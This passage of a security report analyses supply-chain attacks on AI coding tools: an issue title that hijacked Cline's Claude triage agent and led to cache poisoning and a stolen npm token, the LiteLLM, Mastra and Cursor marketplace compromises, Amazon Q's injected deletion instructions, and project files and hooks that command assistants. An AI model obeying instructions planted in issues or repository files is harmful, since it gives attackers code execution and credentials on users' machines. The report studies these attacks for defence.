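An attacker still couldn't replace existing cache entries directly, because a job can't overwrite them and the triage job lacked permission to delete them. But GitHub gives each repository 10 GB of cache by default and evicts the least recently used entries when a repository exceeds its limit (GitHub, 2025). The attacker could therefore fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, wait for GitHub to evict the real entries, and store poisoned ones under the same keys.

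In 2024 GitHub took about a day to evict cache entries. Khan and Cline write that it now evicts them immediately, but GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced hourly checks. In that case, the attacker might have to keep the triage job running for a while or open a second issue. Either schedule is fast enough for an attack on a job that runs once a night.

Cline's nightly job started at about 2 a.m. UTC and restored its packages from the cache. Any poisoned files would then run in a job that held publish tokens for the Visual Studio Code Marketplace, Open VSX and npm. The production workflow didn't use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each release. However, an attacker with the nightly tokens could skip that workflow and upload a production release directly. The two marketplaces issue tokens per publisher rather than per extension, and Cline used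 one npm package for both nightly and production releases.

### An unanswered report and a stranger's issue

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan then emailed a Cline developer on 8 January and messaged the chief executive on 18 January. A last email on 7 February produced only a ticket number. Such reports often go unanswered; Wang and colleagues reported 187 of the workflow flaws they had found and received 26 responses.

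Meanwhile, someone else had started to attack Cline. The security researcher Michael Bargury recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation. At 03:39 UTC on 28 January, the account copied Cline's repository, and 12 minutes later it opened an issue with a title instructing Claude to install a package. The package's install script fetched and ran another script from the attacker. About five minutes after opening the issue, the attacker closed it and changed the title to "user error". More test issues followed until 31 January.

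Khan didn't publish the flaw until 9 February, so the attacker must have learned of it some other way. Khan had tested the attack in a public copy of Cline's repository, where anyone could read the test issues from 2 January onwards. Khan later confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public "until recently". In the issue title, the attacker asked for a helper package with the same invented name that Khan had used in some of those tests, which is strong evidence that the attacker copied Khan's work. Bargury suggests that the attacker found it by watching Khan's activity on GitHub, which is plausible but harder to establish.

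Several of Cline's nightly jobs then failed between 31 January and 3 February. Each failed without printing anything, during the clean-up step of GitHub's standard component for copying a repository to the runner. Khan recognised this as a sign of Cacheract, a tool Khan had written and published to demonstrate cache poisoning. Cacheract hides in that clean-up step, which can fail silently if the tool is incompatible with the runner.

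### The wrong token

After Khan published the details on 9 February, Cline removed the triage workflow within about 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. It also stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publish tokens. Cline replaced both marketplace tokens, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. It had checked its work on npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which listed none as active but didn't show the exposed one.

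Cline had another chance to catch the mistake. On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and Open VSX tokens for Cline, and passed the warning on to the company. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. There had been no unauthorised releases, but the npm token had not been revoked. If Cline's later account is correct, the Open VSX token had stopped working on 9 February, so the email was wrong about that token.

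At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving npm token to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) compares it with the previous version. Only the file that describes the package had changed, with a new version number and a new install script. The script installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own machine.

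StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. According to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), the company noticed that the release came from a user account instead of Cline's build pipeline and lacked the signed record of origin that Cline's releases normally carried. But users kept receiving it for hours. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's security advisory, records that Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the malicious one at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. Cline also revoked the right token.

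### What Cline confirmed and what others inferred

Cline has confirmed that the triage workflow was vulnerable, that an attacker could have used the cache to reach its publish tokens, and that someone used a compromised token to publish version 2.3.0. But Cline does not say in its post-mortem that this attacker used the cache, and SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. The issue of 28 January and the failed nightly jobs a few days later make the cache by far the most likely route. It is less certain that the person who opened the issue also published the release. Bargury attributes both to one actor with high confidence, but the public evidence linking that actor to the release is mostly circumstantial.

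The thief almost certainly took the token some time before using it on 17 February. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it, which is misleading because Cline had removed the workflow on the day of disclosure. Someone who learned of the attack from Khan's post would have had about half an hour to poison the cache, and would also have needed the nightly job to run before Cline stopped it from using the cache.

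The number of people affected is also unknown. Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads of the malicious version, which fits the program's normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, or about 4,650 every eight hours. But downloads can't be counted as users, because build pipelines and security scanners also download packages, and one developer may do so several times. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day but gave no figure.

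Security companies disagree about how dangerous the release was. Likhith calls OpenClaw especially dangerous to install without permission, because it can run commands, read credentials and keep running in the background, and because versions before 2026.1.29 had a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.8. Plate replies that the install script didn't start OpenClaw's background service, and rates the overall impact as low. The script also fetched the newest version of OpenClaw, which should already have had the fix for that flaw. Plate's case is stronger, though an attacker could have used the same script to steal credentials.

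Cline's advisory rates the incident as low severity, and its post-mortem says no malicious code reached anyone. Yet OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, lists the release as malicious code. The disagreement is largely about what counts as "malicious". OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but a script that secretly installs an agent with access to the user's files is hard to call harmless.

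Bargury believes the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards. The day before the attack on Cline, the same account attacked a test repository that the software company New Relic set up for bug hunters. The account also used a service that security testers commonly use to check whether their code has run. Plate thinks the release looks more like a prank than a serious attack.

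The strongest evidence against a criminal motive is that the attacker didn't spread malware through the editor marketplaces. Whoever poisoned the nightly job probably held the marketplace tokens for several days before 9 February, and could have sent malware to millions of editors that update automatically. Cline checked every release on both marketplaces and found none that it hadn't made. Still, a responsible bug hunter wouldn't install software on thousands of strangers' machines to demonstrate a flaw. Another researcher, Yuval Zacharia, quoted by Snyk, points out that an attacker able to send instructions to an installed agent would need no other malware. There is no public evidence that anyone sent instructions to these copies of OpenClaw, and the attacker's purpose remains unknown.

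### Which single change would have stopped it

The attack had many steps, and a different decision at almost any of them would have stopped it or made it much less serious.

| Step in the attack | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue starts the agent | Let only trusted users start it | Stops the attack, but the agent can't sort strangers' issues |
| Claude obeys the title | Use a more resistant model | Makes the attack harder |
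| Claude runs the attacker's code | Remove the shell | Very probably stops the attack |
| The triage job poisons the cache | Make the cache read-only for jobs that strangers can start | Stops the attack |
| The nightly job loads the poisoned files | Don't use the cache in jobs that hold publish tokens | Stops the attack |
| Nightly tokens can publish production releases | Use a separate package and publisher for nightly releases | Limits the damage to users of nightly releases |
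| The stolen token still works on 17 February | Revoke it, or refuse long-lived tokens altogether | Stops the release of 17 February |

Switching to a more resistant model is the least dependable of these changes. Isbarov and colleagues tried four attacks through the text of issues and pull requests on each of three other Claude models, and none succeeded. But they ran each attack only five times per model, so an attack's true success rate could be as high as 43%, and an attacker who fails can try again by opening another issue.

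Removing the shell would have been much more reliable. Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against nine attacks delivered through pull requests, all of which worked on undefended workflows. Restricting the agent's tools stopped four, including every theft of credentials. Of the five that still worked, four manipulated the agent's judgement and one increased the project's AI bill. The restriction also broke one of five ordinary tasks, because that task needed a shell. An agent that sorts issues can usually work without a shell, and Khan recommended that Cline remove it.

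The same study found that accepting work only from trusted authors stopped all nine attacks. That restriction suits an agent that reviews colleagues' code, but a triage agent is useful mostly for handling reports from strangers. Cline would have lost little more by turning the agent off, as it eventually did, than by restricting it this way.

In June 2026, GitHub made the main branch's cache read-only for jobs that outsiders can trigger, according to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). Under this rule, Cline's triage job couldn't have poisoned the nightly job, even with Cline's other mistakes. A few projects have to move their cache writes to another workflow, but protecting maintainers who have never heard of cache poisoning is worth that small inconvenience.

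The change came more than two years after Khan described the technique. Khan had reported a related weakness to GitHub at the time. The credentials a job uses to write to the cache stayed valid for six hours, even if the job ended sooner. GitHub replied that the findings did not pose a significant security risk. It later stopped jobs from writing to the cache after they finish, but an attacker could still carry out the whole attack while the job was running.

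Short-lived tokens would have given Cline only partial protection. Plate found that a nightly build from the day of the attack had used one, so Cline had already set up the safer method, but Cline hadn't stopped npm from accepting the old kind of token. If it had, the stolen token would have been useless on 17 February, but the attacker could still have requested a short-lived token from inside the nightly job. The release would then have carried a valid record of origin and shown neither of the warning signs that StepSecurity's monitoring relied on.

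The simplest remedy would have been to read Khan's first report, which was sent 27 days before the attacker opened the issue. Once Cline paid attention to the problem, it removed the workflow in half an hour. Cline has admitted that its response was unacceptable and says it is setting up a formal process for handling reports. It now also tests whether a revoked credential still works before treating it as replaced.

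### Whether publication helped users

Khan's decision to publish almost certainly protected users. Cline had done nothing for 39 days, then removed the workflow and replaced the marketplace tokens as soon as the details were public. An attacker could have reached far more people with those tokens than with the npm token. The attacker also didn't need Khan's post, because they had opened the first malicious issue 12 days before it appeared. The publicity may have pushed the thief to use the npm token before Cline could find it. But if Khan had stayed silent, the thief would probably have kept all three tokens, and Cline would have had no reason to look for them.

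The public test repository is harder to justify. Khan could have run the same tests in a private copy, and the attacker seems to have learned a working technique from the public one while Cline was still ignoring the private report. The attacker used Khan's invented package name, which suggests that the repository made the attack easier. A capable attacker might still have found the flaw without it, since Aikido had described this type of workflow in its PromptPwnd report in early December and Cacheract was free to download.

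## Stolen credentials and tampered releases of AI packages and extensions

Whoever published the malicious version of Cline needed only one valid npm token. Other registries and extension marketplaces are open to the same attack. An attacker with a valid credential can send users a malicious version as an ordinary update, without finding a flaw in the program or persuading anyone to try something unfamiliar.

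The project's source code may show no trace of the attack. A release is an archive of files that the publisher uploads to the registry, separately from the source code on GitHub. PyPI and npm don't build the archive from the source or check that the two match. Such a check would be difficult because build tools compress code, generate new files and leave out tests, so legitimate archives often differ from the source. An attacker can therefore take the latest release, add a few lines, raise the version number and upload the result without changing the repository. A developer who reads the code on GitHub before installing the package won't see the added lines. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post from Mozilla.ai, uses the attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 as its example of this mismatch.

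### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM's publish token

LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models, is an attractive target because developers often install it on machines that hold access keys for those models, along with cloud and database credentials. The attackers reached it through Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically in their build pipelines.

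Trivy's repository had a misconfigured workflow of a type that can give outsiders' pull requests access to a project's secrets. Someone exploited it to steal an access token, according to Akamai, a cloud and security company. Three weeks later, on 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP used the token to push malicious code to 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub action. Projects that used a label to stay on an older version therefore received the malicious code too. The group also released a malicious version of the scanner itself, according to The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*.

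LiteLLM's build pipeline gave Trivy, a security scanner, access to publishing credentials as well as the project's code. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), reports that all the pipeline's jobs shared one environment on CircleCI, a commercial build service. That environment held tokens for publishing to PyPI and other registries, and the tokens did not expire. The pipeline also installed Trivy without specifying an exact version, so it accepted a malicious one. During a routine security scan, Trivy could read the PyPI token and send it to the attackers.

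Some accounts, including Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, say the attackers got in through Trivy's GitHub action. But Dholakia and Jaff write that everything ran on CircleCI, and if so, the malicious version of the scanner itself seems a more likely route. Early reports also described a hijacked maintainer account, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) still treated that as a possibility in late March. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 2 April, attributes the attack to an exposed token. The distinction matters for the clean-up because changing an account's password does not necessarily cancel its tokens.

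On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. LiteLLM found no malicious code on the main branch of its repository, and people who had installed the program from source were safe. The company later compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the matching source code and found no tampering.

### What the two versions did

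In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid malicious code in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy server. The code ran when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 contained the same code and added a ".pth" file. Python reads .pth files whenever it starts, mainly to locate installed code, but it also runs certain commands inside them. The malware could therefore run whenever Python started in an environment where version 1.82.8 was installed, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM.

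Official descriptions of the trigger are less precise. PyPI says the malware ran on installation, while OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), a copy of the public advisory, says it ran when a program loaded any part of the package. A user who relied on the advisory might wrongly conclude that an installed but unused copy of version 1.82.8 was harmless.

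The malware searched the machine for SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), passwords for code repositories, database settings, cryptocurrency wallets and the history of typed commands. It also requested access tokens from cloud services and tried to retrieve secrets from Amazon's cloud service for storing passwords and keys. According to OSV, it then sent everything to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's own. It installed a background service, disguised as system telemetry, that kept it running after a restart and contacted a second server for further instructions. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, it started its own workload.

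A programming mistake exposed the attack. The .pth file started another Python process to run the malware, and that process read the same file and started another. The processes multiplied until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, investigated one such crash and reported the malware. McMahon used Claude Code to analyze the malware, according to BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*.

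Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that without this mistake the attackers would still have been stealing secrets unnoticed. That is probably an overstatement, because security companies also watch registries for unusual releases, which is how StepSecurity caught the malicious version of Cline. But malware that didn't crash its victims' machines would very likely have stayed on PyPI longer.

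### How long people could install them

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Quarantine blocks new installations while PyPI's staff investigate. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00 UTC. Xygeni's window of about 5.5 hours runs until the deletion, which explains most of the difference between the two figures.

LiteLLM also uses 16:00 as the cut-off in its advice on which users should check their machines. This caution is sensible because deleting a package from PyPI does not delete every copy. Xygeni notes that the archives remained on the servers that distribute PyPI's files.

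Sources also disagree about when the quarantine began. BestHub puts it at 11:25 UTC, 46 minutes after the first upload, which roughly fits LiteLLM's account. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* puts it at about 13:38, about three hours after the upload. NHS England, part of Britain's health service, gives the same later time, according to The CyberSec Guru. LiteLLM's 40 minutes is the shortest published figure, and the company has the most reason to prefer a short one, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

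### How many copies people downloaded

Trend Micro reports about 3.4 million downloads of LiteLLM in one day. A day has 1,440 minutes, so a rough estimate for a 40-minute window is:

3.4 million × 40 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 94,000 downloads

The estimate assumes that 24 March was a typical day and that people download LiteLLM at a steady rate throughout the day. It also assumes that every download during the window was of a malicious version. This assumption is the weakest, because many projects are set to install a specific older version and would have continued to receive it.

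Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports that Daniel Hnyk searched PyPI's public download records and found 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in 46 minutes. That is less than half the estimate of about 109,000 that the rough method gives for a window of that length. Requests for older versions probably explain much of the gap, though traffic may also have been lighter than average because it was early morning in the United States.

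| End of the window | Length | Rough estimate at 3.4 million downloads a day |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, according to LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | 94,000 |
| Quarantine at 11:25 UTC, according to BestHub | 46 minutes | 109,000 |
| Quarantine at 13:38 UTC, according to Red Sky Alliance | About 3 hours | 423,000 |
| Deletion by 16:00 UTC | About 5 hours 20 minutes | 758,000 |

The last row greatly overstates the danger, since quarantine had stopped normal installations by then. The three-hour row deserves more attention because, if PyPI did not act until 13:38, Hnyk's count covers only the first quarter of the window. At the rate Hnyk found, downloads would have reached about 183,000 over the full three hours.

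As with Cline, none of these figures measures the number of victims. Repeated downloads inflate the total, but a company may download a package once, build it into a container image (a ready-to-run bundle of software) and run that image on hundreds of machines.

Many of those affected may have installed LiteLLM only as a dependency of other software. LiteLLM's notice lists agent frameworks and MCP servers among the programs that could have installed it this way. Hnyk identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had no version restriction that would have excluded the malicious releases. The company's own container image was unaffected because its makers had pinned its dependencies to known versions.

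### The reports of August 2026

The attack looked more serious five months later, when two security companies described data that the attackers appeared to have stolen. The CyberSec Guru reports that CloudSEK analysed about 434,000 files and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. Hudson Rock described an archive of 433,909 files that contained 118,829 sets of data from build-pipeline runners, and attributed those sets to 2,488 corporate domains.

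The file counts are so close that both companies probably examined the same archive, so their similar totals are weaker confirmation than two independent counts would be. The runner data averages about 48 sets per domain, which is plausible because one organisation may run its pipeline many times a day. Both companies had to infer each file's owner from clues such as host names and email domains. Those clues can point to the wrong organisation, for example when a supplier's pipeline contains a customer's name.

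It is also hard to say how much of the data came through LiteLLM. TeamPCP's version of Trivy began collecting secrets from build pipelines five days before the LiteLLM attack, and Datadog Security Labs says the campaign also targeted npm packages and the security company Checkmarx before LiteLLM. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the group put malware into Telnyx, a PyPI package for telephone services.

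The August reports are good evidence that the campaign as a whole collected secrets from many organisations. They are much weaker evidence of later break-ins, because finding a stolen password in an archive doesn't show that anyone used it. But the risk may persist. In July, the FBI warned that credentials stolen by TeamPCP do not necessarily expire when a victim removes the malware. A cloud key copied in March would still work in August unless its owner had replaced it.

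### Mastra and a dependency that began clean

Mastra is an open-source framework for building AI applications. Its packages get more than 28 million downloads a month, according to the cloud security company Wiz. On 17 June 2026, an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and released new versions of more than a hundred Mastra packages.

The account could publish packages across the whole project, although Mastra's normal releases didn't depend on it. Microsoft (2026) found that the build pipeline had published every earlier version of the main package, using the runner's identity instead of a stored token. Like Cline, Mastra had already adopted this safer method but left another way to publish, in this case through a personal account.

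The only change to Mastra's main package was a new dependency called easy-day-js, and the GitHub repository had no corresponding change. The attacker put no malicious code in Mastra's own packages. The dependency's name imitates dayjs, a genuine date library with 57 million weekly downloads. The attacker also copied dayjs's code, author name and repository address.

The attacker released easy-day-js in two stages:

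| Time (UTC) | What the attacker released |
|---|---|
| 16 June, 07:05 | easy-day-js 1.11.21, containing only genuine dayjs code |
| 17 June, 01:01 | easy-day-js 1.11.22, with a malicious install script |
| 17 June, 01:20 | New versions of Mastra's packages that depend on easy-day-js |

For nearly 18 hours, easy-day-js was a clean, working date library. The Mastra packages then required version 1.11.21 or a later compatible one, and npm installed 1.11.22, which was malicious. A developer who inspected 1.11.21, the exact version named in Mastra's package file, would have seen only the clean code.

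The install script downloaded a second program that let the attacker send commands to the machine. That program checked browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions, copied the browsing history and set itself to start whenever the user logged in. On some machines, the attacker then installed another backdoor by hand. A month later, npm decided to turn install scripts off by default, a change that would probably have stopped this attack in the form it took.

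Published counts of the affected packages range from Wiz's 116 to Microsoft's "140+", and neither company explains the difference. Wiz counted packages that the attacker republished over 27 minutes, so its figure may leave out any released before or after that. Companies also publish counts while npm is still removing packages, and a list of malicious versions will be longer than a list of packages if the attacker released any package twice. The difference matters little to users, since most installations of Mastra use several of its packages.

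Two days later, Microsoft attributed the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state-backed group that mostly steals cryptocurrency. The servers and the attacker's behaviour after breaking in matched the group's earlier operations, and the group had used the same hand-installed backdoor before. Microsoft also blames Sapphire Sleet for the attack on axios. The search for cryptocurrency wallets fits Microsoft's attribution, though many ordinary criminals want them too. The reused backdoor is stronger evidence, but outsiders can't easily check it because much of it comes from Microsoft's own monitoring.

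### Amazon Q and a change in the public source code

Comparing a release with its source code would have exposed the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Mastra, but not that of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. In July 2025, the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code carried malicious instructions. According to the Amazon Web Services (AWS) security bulletin on the incident (CVE-2025-8217), the attacker used a GitHub token with overly broad permissions to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's automated release process included that code in version 1.84.0.

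The added code was meant to make the assistant delete users' files and cloud resources. It reached users, but AWS says that a syntax error stopped it from running and that it changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

In this case, the release matched the repository and came from AWS's own pipeline, so verifying its origin would not have helped users. Someone needed to catch the change in the public repository before AWS released it, but nobody did.

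### Open VSX and its leaked tokens

Cursor and several other AI code editors are built on the open-source code of Visual Studio Code. Microsoft reserves its own extension marketplace for its own products, so these editors mostly rely on Open VSX, a marketplace run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. An attacker who steals an Open VSX token can therefore reach users of many AI editors.

In October 2025, Wiz told Open VSX that developers had accidentally left publish tokens in public code repositories. Barbero (2025) confirms in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* that an attacker could have used a small number of them to publish or alter extensions. The security company Koi also reported a malware campaign called GlassWorm, in which attackers had used some of the leaked tokens to publish malicious extensions. The Eclipse Foundation revoked the tokens, removed the malicious extensions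 it knew of, and says it had contained the incident by 21 October.

Barbero disputes two parts of Koi's report. Koi called GlassWorm a self-propagating worm, but Barbero says it stole developers' credentials and did not spread by itself. The disagreement is partly about definition, since the malware spreads when an attacker uses stolen credentials to publish more infected extensions, but a person has to do the publishing. Barbero also argues that Koi's figure of 35,800 downloads overstates the number of users affected, because the attackers used bots to make their extensions look popular. This objection is plausible because attackers have good reason to inflate download counts, though the Eclipse Foundation has an interest in a lower number and offers no estimate of its own.

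Open VSX began giving its tokens a recognisable prefix, which lets automated scanners find them in public code. It also planned to shorten token lifetimes, simplify revocation and scan each extension before publishing it. These measures address leaked tokens and obviously malicious uploads, but they do not protect a copy of an extension after it has left Open VSX.

### Recommended extensions that did not exist

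An attacker could also reach users of these editors without stealing anything. Visual Studio Code recommends extensions that suit a developer's work, such as a PostgreSQL extension for someone who has that database installed. Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae inherited Microsoft's list of recommendations along with the rest of the editor. But many of the extensions on the list existed only in Microsoft's marketplace, and nobody had claimed their names on Open VSX.

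Anyone could therefore register one of those names and upload any code under it. The editor would then recommend the attacker's extension to the developers most likely to want the real one. They would have little reason to suspect it, because the editor had suggested it and its name was correct.

Koi discovered the problem and registered a placeholder under the name of a PostgreSQL extension. More than 500 people installed it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*. The placeholder had far fewer installs than LiteLLM had downloads, but it used only one name on the list and did nothing useful. Cursor, Windsurf and Google have since released fixes, and the Eclipse Foundation has added safeguards to Open VSX and removed unofficial contributors.

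### From Fireworks AI to Cursor's marketplace

The attack on Cursor's marketplace in October 2026 began with a single leaked key. Cursor stored records of its users' sessions with coding agents and used those records to train models. It shared some of them through an online storage folder with Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs AI models for others. Cursor had given Fireworks a key that let it read the folder but not change it.

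Fireworks suffered two breaches that month. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and blamed a well-known criminal group, which had stolen secrets and billing information. In the second, on 23 and 24 October, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines by breaking into a cloud provider it used. Cursor does not specify in *An update on our recent security incident* which breach exposed its key.

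From there, according to Cursor, the attack went through these steps:

1. The attacker used the key to copy the session records, most of them from 2025.
2. A few of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. Those credentials gave the attacker access to some of the online services that Cursor's staff used.
4. Those services held old source code, customer support messages and more credentials.
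5. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker change the files in the cache that served Cursor's extension marketplace.

The records were more dangerous than Cursor seems to have realised. A coding agent reads settings files and command output, so a record of its work can easily contain a password or an access key. Cursor says that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had such credentials exposed, but the attacker needed only a few that worked. Starting with a key that could only read old data, the attacker eventually gained a way to distribute software.

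Cursor's marketplace copies extensions from Open VSX into a cache and sends users the cached copies. On 29 October, the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly into that cache under the extension's genuine name. The attacker had not published anything, Open VSX still had the clean version, and Anthropic's systems were untouched. Neither a stricter check on publish tokens nor a scan at Open VSX would have caught the change.

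The altered copies were available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users received one, counting everyone who requested the affected versions from the cache that day. Rojas (2026) notes in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that Cursor first named only version 2.1.313 and later added 2.1.312. Someone who had checked only for the first version might have wrongly concluded that their machine was safe.

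### Why the backdoor mostly failed and why uninstalling is not enough

The malicious code was supposed to let the attacker log in to each developer's machine through SSH, the standard system for controlling a computer remotely. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension added the attacker's key to the list of keys that the machine accepts, then tried to switch on the machine's SSH service and open a tunnel to the attacker's server. Firewalls usually block outside connections to a developer's laptop, but the laptop itself would have opened this tunnel, and the attacker could have used it to reach the laptop.

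On most machines, the attack failed because it could not turn on the SSH service. Doing so requires administrator rights, which code editors and their extensions don't normally have, and the malicious code also contained errors. Without the service, the attacker could not log in through the tunnel. But some developers already have SSH turned on so that they can work remotely, and the lack of administrator rights would have protected their machines less.

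Other parts of the code did work, and sent the attacker the machine's name, the user's name and email address, the folders in use and the names of environment variables. They did not send the variables' values, which often include access keys, but the attacker could use the names alone to identify machines worth investigating further.

Uninstalling the extension removes the altered program but not the changes it made elsewhere. The attacker's key remains on the list of accepted keys, and separate background scripts try to reopen the tunnel about once a minute. These scripts can no longer connect, because Cursor got the hosting company to shut down the attacker's server. But a machine that still accepts the key is exposed if its owner later switches on SSH and the attacker can reach it some other way. Cursor has published cleanup scripts that remove the key and the background scripts. It also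 advises affected users to replace, from a different computer, any credentials that were accessible from the machine.

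## Files and malware that command the assistant on a developer's machine

AI coding assistants take instructions and settings from whatever project the developer is working on. An attacker who can get a developer to open a folder therefore needs much less access than the one who altered Cursor's marketplace, who first had to work through several companies' systems.

Teams can keep the assistant's configuration files in the repository so that everyone who copies the project has the same coding style, automatic checks and connections to other tools. But as Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) point out in *Caught in the Hook*, anyone who can change the repository can change these files too, and reviewers rarely examine them as closely as code.

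### What an assistant loads with a project

Claude Code reads a rules file called CLAUDE.md, Codex reads AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md. These files affect only the model, so an attacker who writes to one still needs the model to follow the instructions in it.

Other project files act on the harness instead. If a project defines a session-start hook, the harness runs the hook's command itself, so the model has no chance to refuse. A project's settings can also name a command to start a local MCP server. The harness runs that command when the session opens, even if it doesn't actually start a server.

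| What the project contains | What it does | Does the model have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file | Adds to the model's standing instructions | Yes |
| List of pre-approved tools | Removes the approval prompt for certain actions | Yes, because the model must still choose the action |
| Hook | Runs a command at a set moment | No, though some hooks wait until the model uses a tool |
| MCP server settings | Start a program when the session opens | No |
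| Environment settings | Change where the assistant sends data or which programs it runs | No |
| A program with a familiar name | Runs when the assistant or editor looks for the real one | No |

Environment settings are the easiest to overlook. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a test on Claude Code, which runs Git at startup to learn about the project. Claude Code finds Git by searching a list of folders in order, and a project's settings can change that list. The researchers put a folder from the project at the top of that list and saved their own program there under Git's name. Claude Code ran the program before anyone typed a prompt. The program passed each request on to the real Git, so Claude Code kept working normally.

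A developer who had checked that project for hooks would have found none. Blocking the risky settings by name wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because any program can interpret an environment variable in its own way.

### The folder-trust prompt

Most assistants therefore ask developers whether they trust a folder before working in it for the first time. If the developer agrees, the assistant loads the project's settings. If not, it typically falls back to a limited mode or doesn't work properly, according to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*.

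Developers have little evidence for deciding whether to trust a project, because a careful reviewer has to check every place where an attacker could have hidden something malicious. Criminals already exploit this. In a campaign that Microsoft calls Contagious Interview, fake recruiters persuaded developers to copy a project and trust it, and Visual Studio Code then ran a task from the project. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment without valuable credentials.

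Sometimes a project's code runs before the developer has said whether to trust it. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes how Cursor looked for Git in several places, including the open project. On Windows, it ran any program named git.exe in the project's top folder without a prompt, and kept running it while the project stayed open. According to The Hacker News (2026), Mindgard reported this in December 2025 and published the details seven months later, when Cursor still had no patch. Manifold Security found that a project could run commands through Cursor's command-line agent before the trust question appeared, even with the sandbox switched on. Cursor changed the pre-trust behaviour within three days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*.

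In other cases, the prompt appears in time but doesn't explain what the developer is agreeing to. Adversa AI's May 2026 report *TrustFall* compares four command-line assistants. All four started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted the prompt. They also preselected the accepting answer, so pressing Enter once was enough.

| Assistant | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
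|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| GitHub Copilot's command-line agent | No | No |

Claude Code's trust prompt was clearer before version 2.1. It warned that a project's MCP settings could run code, and users could trust the folder but keep those servers turned off. Anthropic replaced that warning with a general question about whether the user created or trusts the project. The new wording refers to executing files "here", but an MCP server can read files anywhere in the user's account.

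Anthropic rejected Adversa AI's report, saying that a user who accepts the prompt consents to the project's whole configuration, so anything that runs afterwards is working as designed. Adversa AI doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to take that position, but argues that users can't consent to something they haven't been told about. It also says Claude Code's warnings are inconsistent. When a project's settings would let Claude act without asking permission, Claude Code shows a separate red warning and preselects refusal. It shows no such warning when the settings approve the project's own MCP servers, although those servers can run without any decision by Claude.

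Adversa AI is probably right about consent, since Anthropic had already written a more informative prompt. But some people would click through that one too. Anthropic now documents a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, though some kinds of session skip it. Such a prompt helps only if a project can't approve its own servers in advance, which the project in Adversa AI's test did.

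The prompt also has a time-of-check to time-of-use weakness, like the one in Anthropic's example workflows. Mindgard tested a project that was harmless at first and had its settings changed later. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran the new command without asking again, because the user had already trusted the folder. An attacker could therefore wait until a team had trusted a project, then steal one member's GitHub token and alter an MCP server's command. The rest of the team would run the altered command after their next routine update.

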